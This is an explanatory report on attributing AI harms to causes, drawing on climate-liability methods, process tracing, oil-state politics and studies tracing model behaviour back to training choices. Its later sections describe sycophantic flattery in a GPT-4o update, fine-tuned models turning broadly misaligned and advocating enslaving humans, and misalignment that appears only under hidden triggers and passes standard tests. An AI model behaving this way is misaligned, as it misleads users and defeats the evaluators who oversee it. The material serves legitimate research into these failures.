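Callahan and Mankin go further and estimate the losses caused by individual fossil fuel companies. Their calculation has three steps:

1. They run a simple climate model about 1,000 times with all recorded emissions, then again without one company's emissions. The difference is that company's contribution to global warming. For Chevron, it is about 0.025°C in 2020, out of total warming of more than 1°C.
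2. They use 80 simulations from more detailed models to translate global warming into local heat, measured as the temperature of the five hottest days of the year in each region.
3. They translate the extra heat into lost income with a statistical relationship estimated from past data. In tropical regions, each extra degree on those five days reduces that year's economic growth by more than one percentage point, though economies recover after two or three years.

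They repeat the loss calculation 10,000 times with different plausible values at each step, so that the uncertainty in one step carries through to the next. They estimate that Chevron's emissions are responsible for $1.98 trillion in losses from extreme heat between 1991 and 2020, with a 90% range from $0.79 trillion to $3.57 trillion.

Callahan and Mankin argue that science is no longer an obstacle to suing such companies. Their evidence is much stronger for total losses than for single events. For the 2010 Russian heatwave, the 90% range for Chevron's effect runs from a gain of about $1 billion to a loss of $7.7 billion, so the calculation does not establish that Chevron's emissions made Russia poorer that year. The method also covers only heat. Dartmouth's *Science lays out framework to assess climate liability of fossil fuel majors* notes that victims of Hurricane Helene, which flooded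 western North Carolina in 2024, could not readily use it.

The estimated damage also depends on the start date. An emitter responsible for 5% of global emissions caused $4.2 trillion in heat losses if the count begins in 1850. The total falls to $3.3 trillion if the count begins in 1977, when ExxonMobil first successfully projected global warming, and to $2.5 trillion if it begins in 1990, around the time scientists reached a consensus on climate change. Callahan and Mankin leave this choice to the courts. People investigating AI harms would similarly have to choose between counting from the first use of a system and counting from the first warning about it.

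### What society lacks

Several parts of this method also work for AI. An investigator can write out the full claimed chain, estimate each link separately and carry the uncertainty through to the final estimate. The estimates can come from different sources. For example, even after every office has adopted AI, the agency could run a short randomised trial to measure how review time affects the catch rate, then combine the result with records of how much the system's introduction cut review time.

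Researchers have no validated model of society. Climate models rest on physical laws tested in laboratories, and scientists can check the models against past temperatures. Nobody has equations that reproduce the last fifty years of a country's politics, so researchers can't remove AI from them and run them again. A simulation of society without AI would mostly reflect its designer's assumptions.

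Three features of AI make such a model hard to build. First, a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate whichever company emits it, but an hour of AI use has no standard effect, as the different results for the two chatbots in the Turkish school trial show. Second, people, unlike the atmosphere, respond to forecasts, as the agency does when it cuts training in advance. Third, adoption decisions affect one another. When Callahan and Mankin remove Chevron's oil, they assume that no rival sells more in its place, but if one AI supplier had never existed, the agency would probably have bought from another.

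Even the climate calculation relies on a comparison between groups as well as physics, because its last step uses data from many regions with different amounts of heat. Investigators studying AI should therefore estimate as many links as they can while some people and institutions still work without AI.

### Tracing one route step by step

Political scientists often have to explain a single revolution or war with no comparison group. One method they use is process tracing, in which they break a causal claim into steps and look for evidence of each step in documents, interviews and the order of events.

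Evidence can test a claim in two ways. In what political scientists call a hoop test, researchers look for evidence that should exist if the claim is true. Finding it adds little support, but not finding it counts heavily against the claim. In a smoking-gun test, they look for evidence that would be very surprising if the claim were false. Finding it nearly proves the claim, but not finding it does little to weaken it.

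Suppose an investigator starts by thinking a claim is 50% likely. The invented numbers below show how each kind of evidence should change that estimate.

| Evidence (invented) | Chance of finding it if the claim is true | Chance if the claim is false | Probability of the claim if found | Probability if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary | 95% | 60% | 61% | 11% |
| Telling | 30% | 2% | 94% | 42% |

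The method suits a route to disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Governments have needed their citizens to work, pay taxes and serve in the army, so they have had reasons to fund schools and extend political rights. If AI does most of the work, governments will get more of their revenue from AI profits and less from wages. They may then spend less on their citizens and respond less to what citizens want. An investigator could test the claim in one country as follows.

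| Step | Necessary evidence | Telling evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue shifts from wages to AI profits | Tax accounts show the shift, and it follows AI adoption | Most of the lost wage tax comes from employers that replaced staff with AI |
| The government invests less in its citizens because it needs their work less | Education cuts follow the shift, and the officials who made them knew about it | A budget paper recommends the cuts because revenue no longer depends on a skilled workforce |
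| Citizens cannot reverse the cuts | Voters or unions try to reverse them and fail | Minutes show ministers refusing a strike demand because AI can keep services running |

The second step is the hardest to establish. A country might cut its education budget only because it has fewer children, and the cuts could still come after the shift in revenue. The evidence the claim requires would then be present even though the claim was false. The investigator would have to check whether spending per child fell, and whether ministers discussed the birth rate or the tax base.

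The whole chain is also less certain than any single step in it. If each of the three steps is 80% likely, given the ones before it, the chain is only about 51% likely. There may also never have been a document showing that anyone intended the change. Neglect of citizens could spread without any minister deciding on it, because ministers who neglect them balance their budgets more easily and keep their jobs. An investigator who searches only for an incriminating memo would miss this kind of gradual change.

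AI's effects are easier to trace when they pass through a single institution. *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) suggests that AI could swamp public bodies by making complaints and appeals almost effortless to write. A swamped agency would have to restrict who can submit them or stop considering them properly. An investigator would check that submissions rose, that AI wrote many of them, that staff had less time for each, and that the agency restricted access for that reason. The investigator needs to check who wrote them because submissions can also surge without AI. After the 2020 US election, activists flooded local offices with records requests without needing advanced tools, and Maricopa County in Arizona had to move staff away from running elections to deal with them.

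Process tracing can establish that a causal route operated in one place, but it does not give an attributable fraction and cannot show whether governments in general neglect people they no longer need. Testing that general claim requires evidence from many countries, and the best available evidence comes from oil-producing countries.

### Oil revenue and democracy

Oil brings a government money without much work from its citizens. If governments serve citizens because they need their work and taxes, oil wealth should make governments less democratic. Political scientists call this the political resource curse and have argued about it for decades.

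*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) tested the idea on 113 states between 1971 and 1997. Ross scored each state's democracy from 0 to 10 and compared states with different levels of fuel exports, allowing for income, the Muslim share of the population, membership of the OECD (mostly rich countries), and the state's democracy score five years earlier. States with higher fuel exports tended to be less democratic. Ross estimated that a country like Kuwait, whose fuel exports were worth 46% of its GDP, would score about 1.6 points lower than a similar country with no fuel exports.

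Ross proposed three ways oil might have this effect. Governments with oil money can keep taxes low and spend generously, so that people make fewer demands. They can also pay for larger security forces. And growth based on oil may not produce the educated and specialised workforce that tends to press for democracy. Only the tax part of the first explanation closely matches the claim that states listen to people whose taxes they need, and that part is disputed. Ross cites John Waterbury, a specialist on the Middle East, who found little evidence that taxation there had ever led to demands for democracy. Heavy taxes had caused revolts, but the rebels did not then ask for representation.

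Oil states may also differ from other states in ways that Ross did not measure. A common remedy is country fixed effects, which remove every stable difference between countries and leave only changes within each country over time. Ross reports in a footnote that oil was no longer statistically significant when he added them.

Haber and Menaldo based their 2011 challenge on comparisons within countries. They collected data going back to 1800 and examined 53 countries that relied on oil or other minerals. As resource income rose, democracy tended to fall in only eight of these countries, tended to rise in 19, and showed no clear pattern in the other 26. They concluded that there was no resource curse.

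Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and objected to two of the comparisons. They first object that the long history hides a change. No country produced economically significant amounts of oil before 1918, and only four did in 1949. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit. Then governments nationalised the industry, and by one estimate their share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers and other countries became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, the other countries became democratic more than twice as often as the oil producers.

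Their second objection concerns what would have happened without oil. Many oil states became more democratic after the mid-1970s, but countries without oil became much more democratic over the same period, so the oil states fell behind. Comparing oil states only with their own past misses this gap and makes their progress look like evidence against an oil curse.

Comparing the invented agency's reviewers with their own past overstates the effect of AI, but the same comparison understates the effect of oil, because oil states would probably have become more democratic without it. An investigator who finds that a country's citizens have as much influence as they had ten years ago therefore cannot conclude that AI has taken none away, since they might have gained influence without AI.

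Andersen and Ross's result depends on when they say the change happened. In one of their models, an increase in oil income of about $2,600 per person lowers a country's democracy score over five years by 1 point out of 100 if they date the change to 1980, but by 4.7 points if they date it to 1984. A researcher free to choose the date could pick one that favours their conclusion. However, the effect is negative for every date Andersen and Ross tried from 1982 to 1990, and the nationalisations give an independent reason to expect a change around then. Lall later estimated the missing data statistically and also found a negative relationship after nationalisation.

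Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, argue that the resource curse is mostly confined to the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. They consider the small states on its eastern shore a case of survivorship bias, meaning that the states that survived to be counted are unrepresentative. Once they correct for this, they find no evidence of a curse. They also point out that Latin American oil producers became democratic, and that oil may have helped some new democracies last. Schmoll and Swenson, in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, find no consensus on whether the curse exists, but they do see substantial evidence that large oil wealth stabilises authoritarian rule.

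### How far the comparison reaches

The oil research gives some support to the premise that states serve people because they need them, but does not establish it for states in general. The best-supported finding is that oil money helps existing autocracies survive. Andersen and Ross cite studies in which oil has no average effect on countries that are already democratic. Kulveit and colleagues also worry about democracies, where AI would have to weaken institutions that already work. Brooks and Kurtz report in *Oil “Rents” and Political Development* that some researchers think resource wealth stabilises whatever kind of government a country already has. If they are right, AI revenue could entrench a democracy as well as a dictatorship.

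It also matters who receives the money. Before the 1970s, oil had little visible effect on democracy, and Andersen and Ross think this was because companies kept so much of the profit. AI profits currently go mainly to private companies, many of them foreign to most governments. On this reasoning, AI would free a state from its citizens only if the state could tax or take over those profits. A government that could do neither might lose its wage taxes without replacing them, and become poorer and perhaps more dependent on the companies. That could also reduce people's influence, but the oil research does not test this possibility.

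The comparison with oil states may understate the danger in one respect. An oil state still needs human soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders or side with protesters. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to take over much of this work as well. Every oil state so far has needed human security forces, so the history of oil states cannot show how a government would behave without that need.

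Early results could mislead in either direction. Guyana recently discovered a great deal of oil, and Swenson and Schmoll's *Ballots over Barrels* finds that the country's politics have not changed in the way the resource curse predicts. This is useful evidence against a rapid effect, but a few years without change don't rule out a slow effect. When Andersen and Ross measured the effect of oil over five years instead of one, it was almost five times as large.

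Andersen and Ross could detect the effect only because many countries had no oil. Every country may soon use AI, but countries will still differ in how much of their revenue comes from AI profits and how much from wages. Researchers could use those differences to test the revenue route if tax authorities start recording the two sources separately before the shift begins.

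## Tracing later behaviour back to training choices

Comparing offices can show that the AI system made the invented agency's reviewers worse at their work, but not which of the developer's decisions was responsible. Suppose the agency suspects the decision to train the system to write in a confident tone. An investigator has to connect that decision with what the system did years later. The method depends on why the trait took so long to discover.

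### Why a trait shows up late

The trait may have been present since training. The agency's drafts, for example, might have been overconfident from the start of year 1, although nobody measured their tone until year 4. Running the original version of the system on old appeals would show whether they were.

A trait can also stay hidden until the system meets new conditions. Suppose the system is overconfident only about medical reports, and a change in the law makes these common in year 3. The tests used at launch would not have revealed the overconfidence, and repeating them today would not reveal it either. The investigator would have to test the original version on appeals that include medical reports.

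The trait may instead come from another model. If the developer trains the year 5 version on drafts that the year 1 version wrote, the new version may pick up the confident tone even though nobody chose it this time. The investigator would then need to know where the training data came from.

### Comparing saved versions

Training repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Developers usually save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training. An investigator can give checkpoints the same prompts, score the answers for the trait, and find the interval in which it appeared. If the trait persists once it has appeared, testing six well-chosen checkpoints is enough to find the right interval among 64. The investigator then lists everything the developer changed in that interval.

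OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a search of this kind for the origin of a harmless habit. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. The rise did not look alarming at the time, and OpenAI found the main cause only months later, when the habit grew again with GPT-5.4. The word appeared mostly in responses to users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT. That personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, nearly 80 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

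OpenAI then compared answers that used the creature words with answers to the same training tasks that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the answers with creature words higher. OpenAI also found that the habit grew during training by nearly the same proportion with and without the instruction to be nerdy, although the reward applied only when the instruction was present.

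These comparisons are good evidence that the reward caused the habit. OpenAI also suspects that the habit spread when it reused model outputs as training data, and it found many mentions of goblins in the data for GPT-5.5. This is less certain, because OpenAI does not report training a version without those examples. GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause. It mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had the Nerdy personality.

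Checkpoints show when a trait appeared, but a developer may have changed several things between one checkpoint and the next. To separate the effects of those changes, someone has to train the model again.

### Retraining with one choice changed

In a retraining test, the investigator repeats the training with one choice changed and everything else the same, then compares the resulting models. Each version needs several runs, because training involves chance and the same recipe can produce somewhat different models. The comparison directly shows how the model would have differed if that choice had been different, so researchers use it as the standard for judging methods that need less computation.

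The main obstacle is the cost of retraining. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) describes retraining from scratch as intractable in most practical settings. Developers can instead repeat just the last stage of training or use a smaller model, but the results may not carry over to the full system.

A well-documented update to GPT-4o shows what remains uncertain without such a test. OpenAI released the update in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025, when about 500 million people used the service each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The sycophantic new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

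OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the model's sycophancy to several changes in one update. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, changed how the model used memory, and brought in fresher data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before release, the results of automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update.

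Conditions for tracing the cause were unusually good because the delay was a few days, the staff who had made the changes were still there, and OpenAI knew what it had changed. Even so, OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and does not report retraining the model without the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The explanation remains untested but is plausible, especially since *Who's in Charge?* found above-average approval for potentially disempowering conversations.

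A single extra training run might not show which change caused the behaviour, because the effects of the changes could depend on one another. In an invented example, a model flatters users in 5% of answers with none of three changes, 6% with any one of them, 8% with any two and 20% with all three. Adding one change to the old model raises the rate by only 1 point, so each change looks harmless. Removing one from the full update lowers the rate by 12 points, so each seems to account for most of the 15-point rise. To find this pattern, the developer would have to train a model with each of the eight combinations, or 40 models if it repeated each combination five times.

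### Influence functions

Training data attribution methods estimate which training examples contributed to a model's behaviour. The best-known method, the influence function, estimates what would happen if the developer removed one example and retrained, without actually retraining. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, write it in this form:

influence of z on z′ = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

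- z is a training example and z′ is the output under investigation.
- L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a text. The lower the loss, the more likely the model is to write that text.
- ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on the training example. It shows how the loss would respond to a small change in each parameter.
- H is the Hessian, which measures how sharply the average training loss curves around the final parameters. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, estimates how far the parameters would move if the example counted for less. They move further where the loss is flatter.
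- ∇L(z′)ᵀ converts that movement into a change in the loss on the output. The ᵀ means that the two lists of numbers are multiplied item by item and added up.

Dividing the score by the number of training examples gives the predicted rise in loss if the example had been left out of training. A large positive score therefore means that, without the example, the model would have been less likely to produce the output.

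An invented model with one parameter shows how the formula works. The parameter is the number of days the model predicts an appeal will take. The training data are 100 appeals, of which 50 took one day and 50 took nine, so the model predicts five. If the loss is half the squared error, H is 1. For an appeal that took six days, the gradient is 5 − 6 = −1. For a nine-day appeal in the training data, it is 5 − 9 = −4. The score is 4, so removing that nine-day appeal should raise the loss on the six-day appeal by 4/100, or 0.040. Retraining without it raises the loss by 0.041, very close to the formula's estimate.

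The approximation fails when the change is large. Adding up the scores of all 50 nine-day appeals predicts that the loss will rise by 2, but retraining without them raises it by 12 and lowers the model's prediction to one day. Investigators will often face this problem because a training choice usually affects thousands of examples at once.

The formula also assumes that training has reached a point where the loss curves upwards in every direction, but developers rarely train large neural networks that far. Their loss often has directions that are flat or curve downwards, where the inverse Hessian is undefined or misleading. The standard fixes make the calculation possible, but the result is no longer quite the effect of removing the example. The Hessian of a model with a billion parameters also has a billion times a billion entries, so researchers have to approximate it roughly.

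Influence functions give weaker estimates after long training because they use only the model's final parameters. They do not account for when the model was trained on an example or how that example changed what it learned from later data. Some methods follow all of training, but they are harder to apply to many outputs. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) cites several studies that found influence functions fragile, numerically unstable and inaccurate on larger networks.

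### How well attribution finds the right data

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes two common ways to evaluate data attribution methods. Researchers can check whether a method ranks known supporting examples first, or whether it predicts the results of retraining on random parts of the data. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) uses the second approach, with 100 models each trained on a different random half of the training data. For each test text, it compares the predicted ranking of the models with their actual ranking.

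Sindlinger and colleagues combined retraining with a search for known examples. They trained one model on the full training data and another on the same data without the sentences containing a particular grammatical pattern or fact. They kept only the test questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong. They had good reason to think the removed sentences made the difference on those questions, so they could check whether influence functions identified those sentences.

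The results varied widely. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked examples contained the right pattern. For reflexive words such as "himself", the best method reached only 30%, while an ordinary keyword search reached 100%. For facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, the best results were 35% on one collection of texts and 26% on Wikipedia.

A highly ranked sentence may still be relevant even if it lacks the target pattern. For example, a model may learn something about "the boy hurt himself" from "the boy hurt his knee". The results for facts are harder to defend, because 66% of the highest-ranked Wikipedia sentences mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, and only 19% mentioned both. The models were also small by current standards, and Sindlinger and colleagues trained each version only once.

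*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites recent studies in which influence estimates for language models only weakly matched the effects of actually changing the training data. A ranked list of influential examples is therefore better for choosing what to test by retraining than for proving a cause. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone could choose whichever method supports the claim they want to make. To guard against that, investigators should name their method before they see the results.

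### Narrow training with broad effects

An investigator may not know what kind of training data to look for, because the data that caused a behaviour can be about something quite different. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported an example of this, which they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming, and argued for enslaving humans.

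In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced this result with code and extended it to eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. For each field, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on either correct or incorrect answers, and only the incorrect answers made the model broadly misaligned. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Because only the answers differed between the two training sets, the comparison is strong evidence that the incorrect answers caused the misalignment.

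Tracing the behaviour further back is harder. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security. Between 17% and 35% of the models' answers to general questions were then misaligned, compared with less than 0.5% after training on good answers. The team identified patterns of internal activity that the harmful training had strengthened. Artificially strengthening one of these patterns in an aligned model produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time.

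Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for text that activated these patterns, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on the documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that an AI model had written from the same material did. The stories may still have contributed to the behaviour during the models' original training. The researchers could not check this because the developers have not disclosed the original training data, and the web documents were only a substitute for it.

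In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on human answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. Both the most upvoted and the most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, though the downvoted ones caused more. The question-and-answer format may therefore matter more than whether an AI wrote the text. But Wang and colleagues found broad misalignment from human data only when the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

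The trait may also be present before the behaviour appears. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that the persona behind emergent misalignment can be extracted from a model before any harmful fine-tuning. An investigator who compared only the checkpoints' answers would trace the problem to the fine-tuning and miss the part of the cause that came from earlier training.

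### Misalignment that standard tests miss

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) shows how a trait can be present at release but appear only under particular conditions. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. On the standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of answers were misaligned, even when 90% of the training data was insecure code. But when the same questions came with an instruction to format the answers as Python code, a model trained on only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time.

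The trigger can be much less technical. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data was fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest was safe recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when it was a fishing trip.

Further training on good examples can hide emergent misalignment instead of removing it. Wang and colleagues found that 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress it completely. Dubiński and colleagues used up to 10,000 examples and still found models that passed the standard tests but gave misaligned answers when the prompt resembled the insecure code in their training data. Passing tests at launch is therefore weak evidence that a model lacked a trait. Someone investigating years later should test the original model with prompts that resemble its training data, which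 they can only do if they know what that data contained.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Cloud and colleagues (2025) discovered a way for one model to pass on a trait through data that do not seem to contain it. They called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. The researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
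2. They discard any answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
3. They fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining numbers, without telling it anything about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal. In some experiments, it now says "cat" much more often.

Anyone who inspected the student model's training data would see only numbers. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a skill can pass between models in a similar way. A student model got better at counting letters after training on a skilled teacher model's answers to unrelated questions, though it remained far worse than the teacher.

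Researchers disagree about how often this would happen in practice. Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is a fragile product of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute because it trains a small add-on and leaves the model's original parameters unchanged. In their experiments, the effect depended on the size of the add-on and disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the model's opening instructions. In one example, a student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when it had the same opening instructions as in training, but in only 12.9% without them, compared with 8.9% before training.

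Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find transfer when they trained all the parameters of Pythia, a small model, so transfer does not require LoRA. They also tested whether the teacher and student have to be versions of the same model. Cloud and colleagues had suggested that the two might need to start training from the same parameters. Tang and colleagues counted how often a student preferred its teacher's animal more strongly than any student in a control group did, where the teachers had no such preference.

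| Teacher and student (Pythia models) | Runs in which the student exceeded every control | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters, same order of training data | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

All four rates are well above chance, but the effect between different models is usually tiny. This may help explain why *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models. A Qwen student chose cats 2.0% of the time before training on numbers from an OLMo model that favoured cats, and 1.2% afterwards. Inheritance is therefore a more plausible explanation when a developer trains a new version on output from a closely related model than on output from an unrelated one.

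Removing suspicious examples may not prevent the transfer. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that matched only how often the teacher used each number. The random numbers still produced 40% to 92% of the original effect in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. When the signal lies in the overall frequencies, no single example is responsible, so ranking individual examples is unlikely to reveal the source, and the investigator needs to know which model generated the data.

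### The dispute over model collapse

Training on model output can also cause a gradual loss of quality, which Shumailov and colleagues called model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They showed that when each generation of a model learns from the output of the one before, rare content disappears first and the output eventually degrades.

The loss can happen by chance, even if nobody makes a bad decision. Suppose the invented agency trains its first system on 200 human decisions, two of which concern an unusual kind of disability. Each later version learns only from 200 drafts by its predecessor and reproduces whatever proportions they contain. There is a 13% chance that the first 200 drafts include no such case, and if so, no later version will be trained on one. The chance that these cases have vanished is a little over half after five generations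 and about 70% after ten.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that the result depends on throwing the old data away. If developers keep the original data and add each generation's output to it, errors stop building up. In a simple statistical model, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations when new data replace old, but never exceeds about 1.64 times the first generation's error when the data accumulate. The agency could keep its 200 human decisions in every training set, so that the two unusual cases would never disappear, though they might become a smaller share of the total.

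This is a convincing answer to the claim that collapse is inevitable. It is less reassuring about quality in general, since Dohmatob and colleagues argued in *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) that even a small share of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. Keeping the original data also may not prevent a specific trait from spreading. If a reward encourages a model to mention goblins and the developer trains the next model on its output, the habit may persist even if the developer has kept all its human-written text.

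### From the output to its effect on people

Even a perfect retraining test shows only that a training choice changed what a model writes, not that the writing affected anyone. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update, for example, describes the model's behaviour but does not measure how many people acted on its advice or what happened to them. *Who's in Charge?* has a related limitation because it mostly measures potential harm.

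A developer could study this link when it tests an update on a small group of users before release. If it chose the group at random, it could later compare those users with people who kept the old version, asking both groups about their decisions and relationships as well as whether they liked the answers. The comparison would have to continue for months to detect a slow-onset harm, and the developer could not give everyone the update until it ended.

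The invented agency can estimate the two links separately and combine them. Suppose the developer retrains the system without rewarding a confident tone, and the share of confident drafts falls from 50% to 10%. Then, at the end of year 4, the agency plants the same errors in confident and plain drafts and assigns them to reviewers at random. Reviewers catch 70% of the errors in plain drafts and 50% in confident ones. The overall catch rate is therefore 60% with the original system and would be 68% with the retrained one. Rewarding a confident tone would account for 8 of the 15 points that the agency attributes to AI.

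That calculation assumes that a confident draft affects only the reviewer's work on that draft. If reviewers have also learned from years of confident drafts to trust the plain ones, the effect of the developer's choice is larger than calculated. To measure it, the agency would have to give some offices the retrained system and follow their reviewers for several years.

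## How causal explanation should treat causes far back in time

Philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century about whether distance in time weakens a cause. The better arguments suggest that time alone does not, though many people share the intuition that it does. The developer of the invented agency's system could accept that its reward for a confident tone accounts for 8 of the 15 points, and still object that the decision is too old to matter. Since then a director has bought the system, managers have halved the time for reviews, and reviewers have approved thousands of drafts. Whether an old cause like this one has weakened depends on what carried its effect forward and how much of the effect was passed on.

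### What carries the effect forward

Hume, in *Of knowledge and probability*, part of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), held that a cause must be contiguous with its effect, because nothing can act at a time or place even slightly removed from its own. He did not rule out distant causes, because he wrote that when one thing seems to affect another from far away, people commonly find a chain of causes between them, each touching the next, and presume the chain exists when they can't find it. He may not have been fully convinced that contiguity is necessary. According to *What Hume Really Thought about Causation*, he expressed reservations in a footnote and dropped the requirement from his later *Enquiry*.

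In 1921, Bertrand Russell considered causes that act across a gap in time. A burnt child fears fire, and the smell of peat smoke recalls an old scene only to someone who was there. The obvious explanation is that the experience changed the brain, but nobody in Russell's day could observe the change. He suggested that psychologists could instead write laws of the form "A in the past, together with X now, causes Y now", with nothing in between. He saw no objection in principle, since he thought a causal law only describes what regularly follows what. But he did not think such causation likely, and his working hypothesis was that the past acts through changes in the body. Bernecker, in *Russell on Mnemic Causation*, argues more firmly that any account of memory needs these bodily traces.

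An investigator can use a law of Russell's form before anyone has found the carrier. "Two years of heavy use, together with a confident draft today, leads to missed errors" might predict well, and the agency could respond by limiting use. But the agency couldn't work out from such a law how to undo the damage, and a confounder could produce the same pattern. Anyone who claims that a decision about AI is causing harm years later should therefore name something that exists today because of that decision, and show that the harm depends on that thing.

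| Carrier (invented agency) | What it carries forward | How the effect can fade | A way to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights, the parameters fixed in training | The confident tone | Hardly at all while the agency runs the same version | Run the old version on saved appeals |
| Lost skills | Years of missed practice | Reviewers retrain, or leave and make room for better-trained ones | Test reviewers without the system |
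| A contract | The commitment to one supplier | The contract ends | Compare agencies whose contracts ended at different times |
| A law or internal rule | A deadline that assumes AI drafts | Someone repeals it | Compare catch rates before and after the repeal |

The agency could separate some of these carriers by moving people. Suppose that at the end of year 4, reviewers catch 60% of planted errors at the early adopters and 75% at offices without AI. The agency picks reviewers at random, swaps them between the two groups of offices and tests them in their first week. Reviewers moved from early adopters to offices without AI catch 70%, and those moved the other way catch 65%. So 10 of the 15 points come from the office, with its confidently worded drafts and short reviews, and 5 come from the reviewer. If the agency withdrew the system and restored the old review times, it would recover the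 10 points almost at once, but the other 5 would take longer.

Lost skills fit Hume's account badly because their cause is partly an absence. No connected process can run from a training course that never took place to a later loss of skill. Hall's *Two Concepts of Causation* handles such cases by distinguishing two causal relations. In production, one event brings about another through a connected process, as Hume required. Dependence means only that the effect would not have happened without the cause, and an omission can meet that condition. The training cut is a cause in the sense of dependence, so an investigator who looks only for a connected process will miss it. The earlier comparison between new recruits and longer-serving reviewers could reveal it.

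### Chains that fade and processes that don't

Some causes do get weaker with distance. Suppose a careful manager once taught one office a checking routine that raised its catch rate by 10 points. Each new intake of reviewers learns the routine from the one before and picks up four-fifths of the benefit. After six intakes, the share of the original change that survives is

0.8⁶ = 0.26

or 2.6 points. To detect what is left, the office would need about 15 times as many planted errors as it needed at the start, because the sample size grows with the inverse square of the effect.

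The benefit shrinks with each handover, however long the handovers take. Six handovers in one year would lose as much as six in thirty years. The number of links is also an unreliable guide to the loss, because the same process can be divided into more steps. If each handover is split into a lecture and a week of shadowing, the chain has twelve links that each pass on about 0.89 of what they receive, but the total loss is the same. Links can also amplify an effect. Six links that each pass on 1.1 times what they receive would turn 10 points into almost 18.

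Other processes preserve an early event indefinitely. The standard example is the Pólya urn, which takes its name from the mathematician George Pólya. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and keeps repeating this. Before the first draw, the expected final share of red is 1/2. If the first ball is red, the urn holds two red balls and one blue, so the share of red is 2/3. The next draw raises the share to 3/4 with probability 2/3, or lowers it to 2/4 with probability 1/3:

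(2/3 × 3/4) + (1/3 × 2/4) = 2/3

The same thing happens at every later draw, so the expected share of red stays at 2/3, even though the share in any one urn may end up at almost any value.

In the urn, an early draw matters more than a late one. Drawing red instead of blue changes the expected final share of red by 1/3 on the first draw, by 1/12 on the tenth and by about 1/100 on the hundredth. But the first draw doesn't determine which color ends up in the majority, because blue does so in a quarter of the urns that start with a red draw.

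A market for AI systems could behave as a Pólya urn. Suppose two agencies have bought from rival suppliers, and every later agency picks one earlier buyer at random and copies its choice. The third agency's choice would still be affecting the market when the hundredth agency bought. So an investigator can't assume that an old cause has faded or lasted without finding out whether later steps weaken its effect or keep adding to it.

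### The dispute over the keyboard

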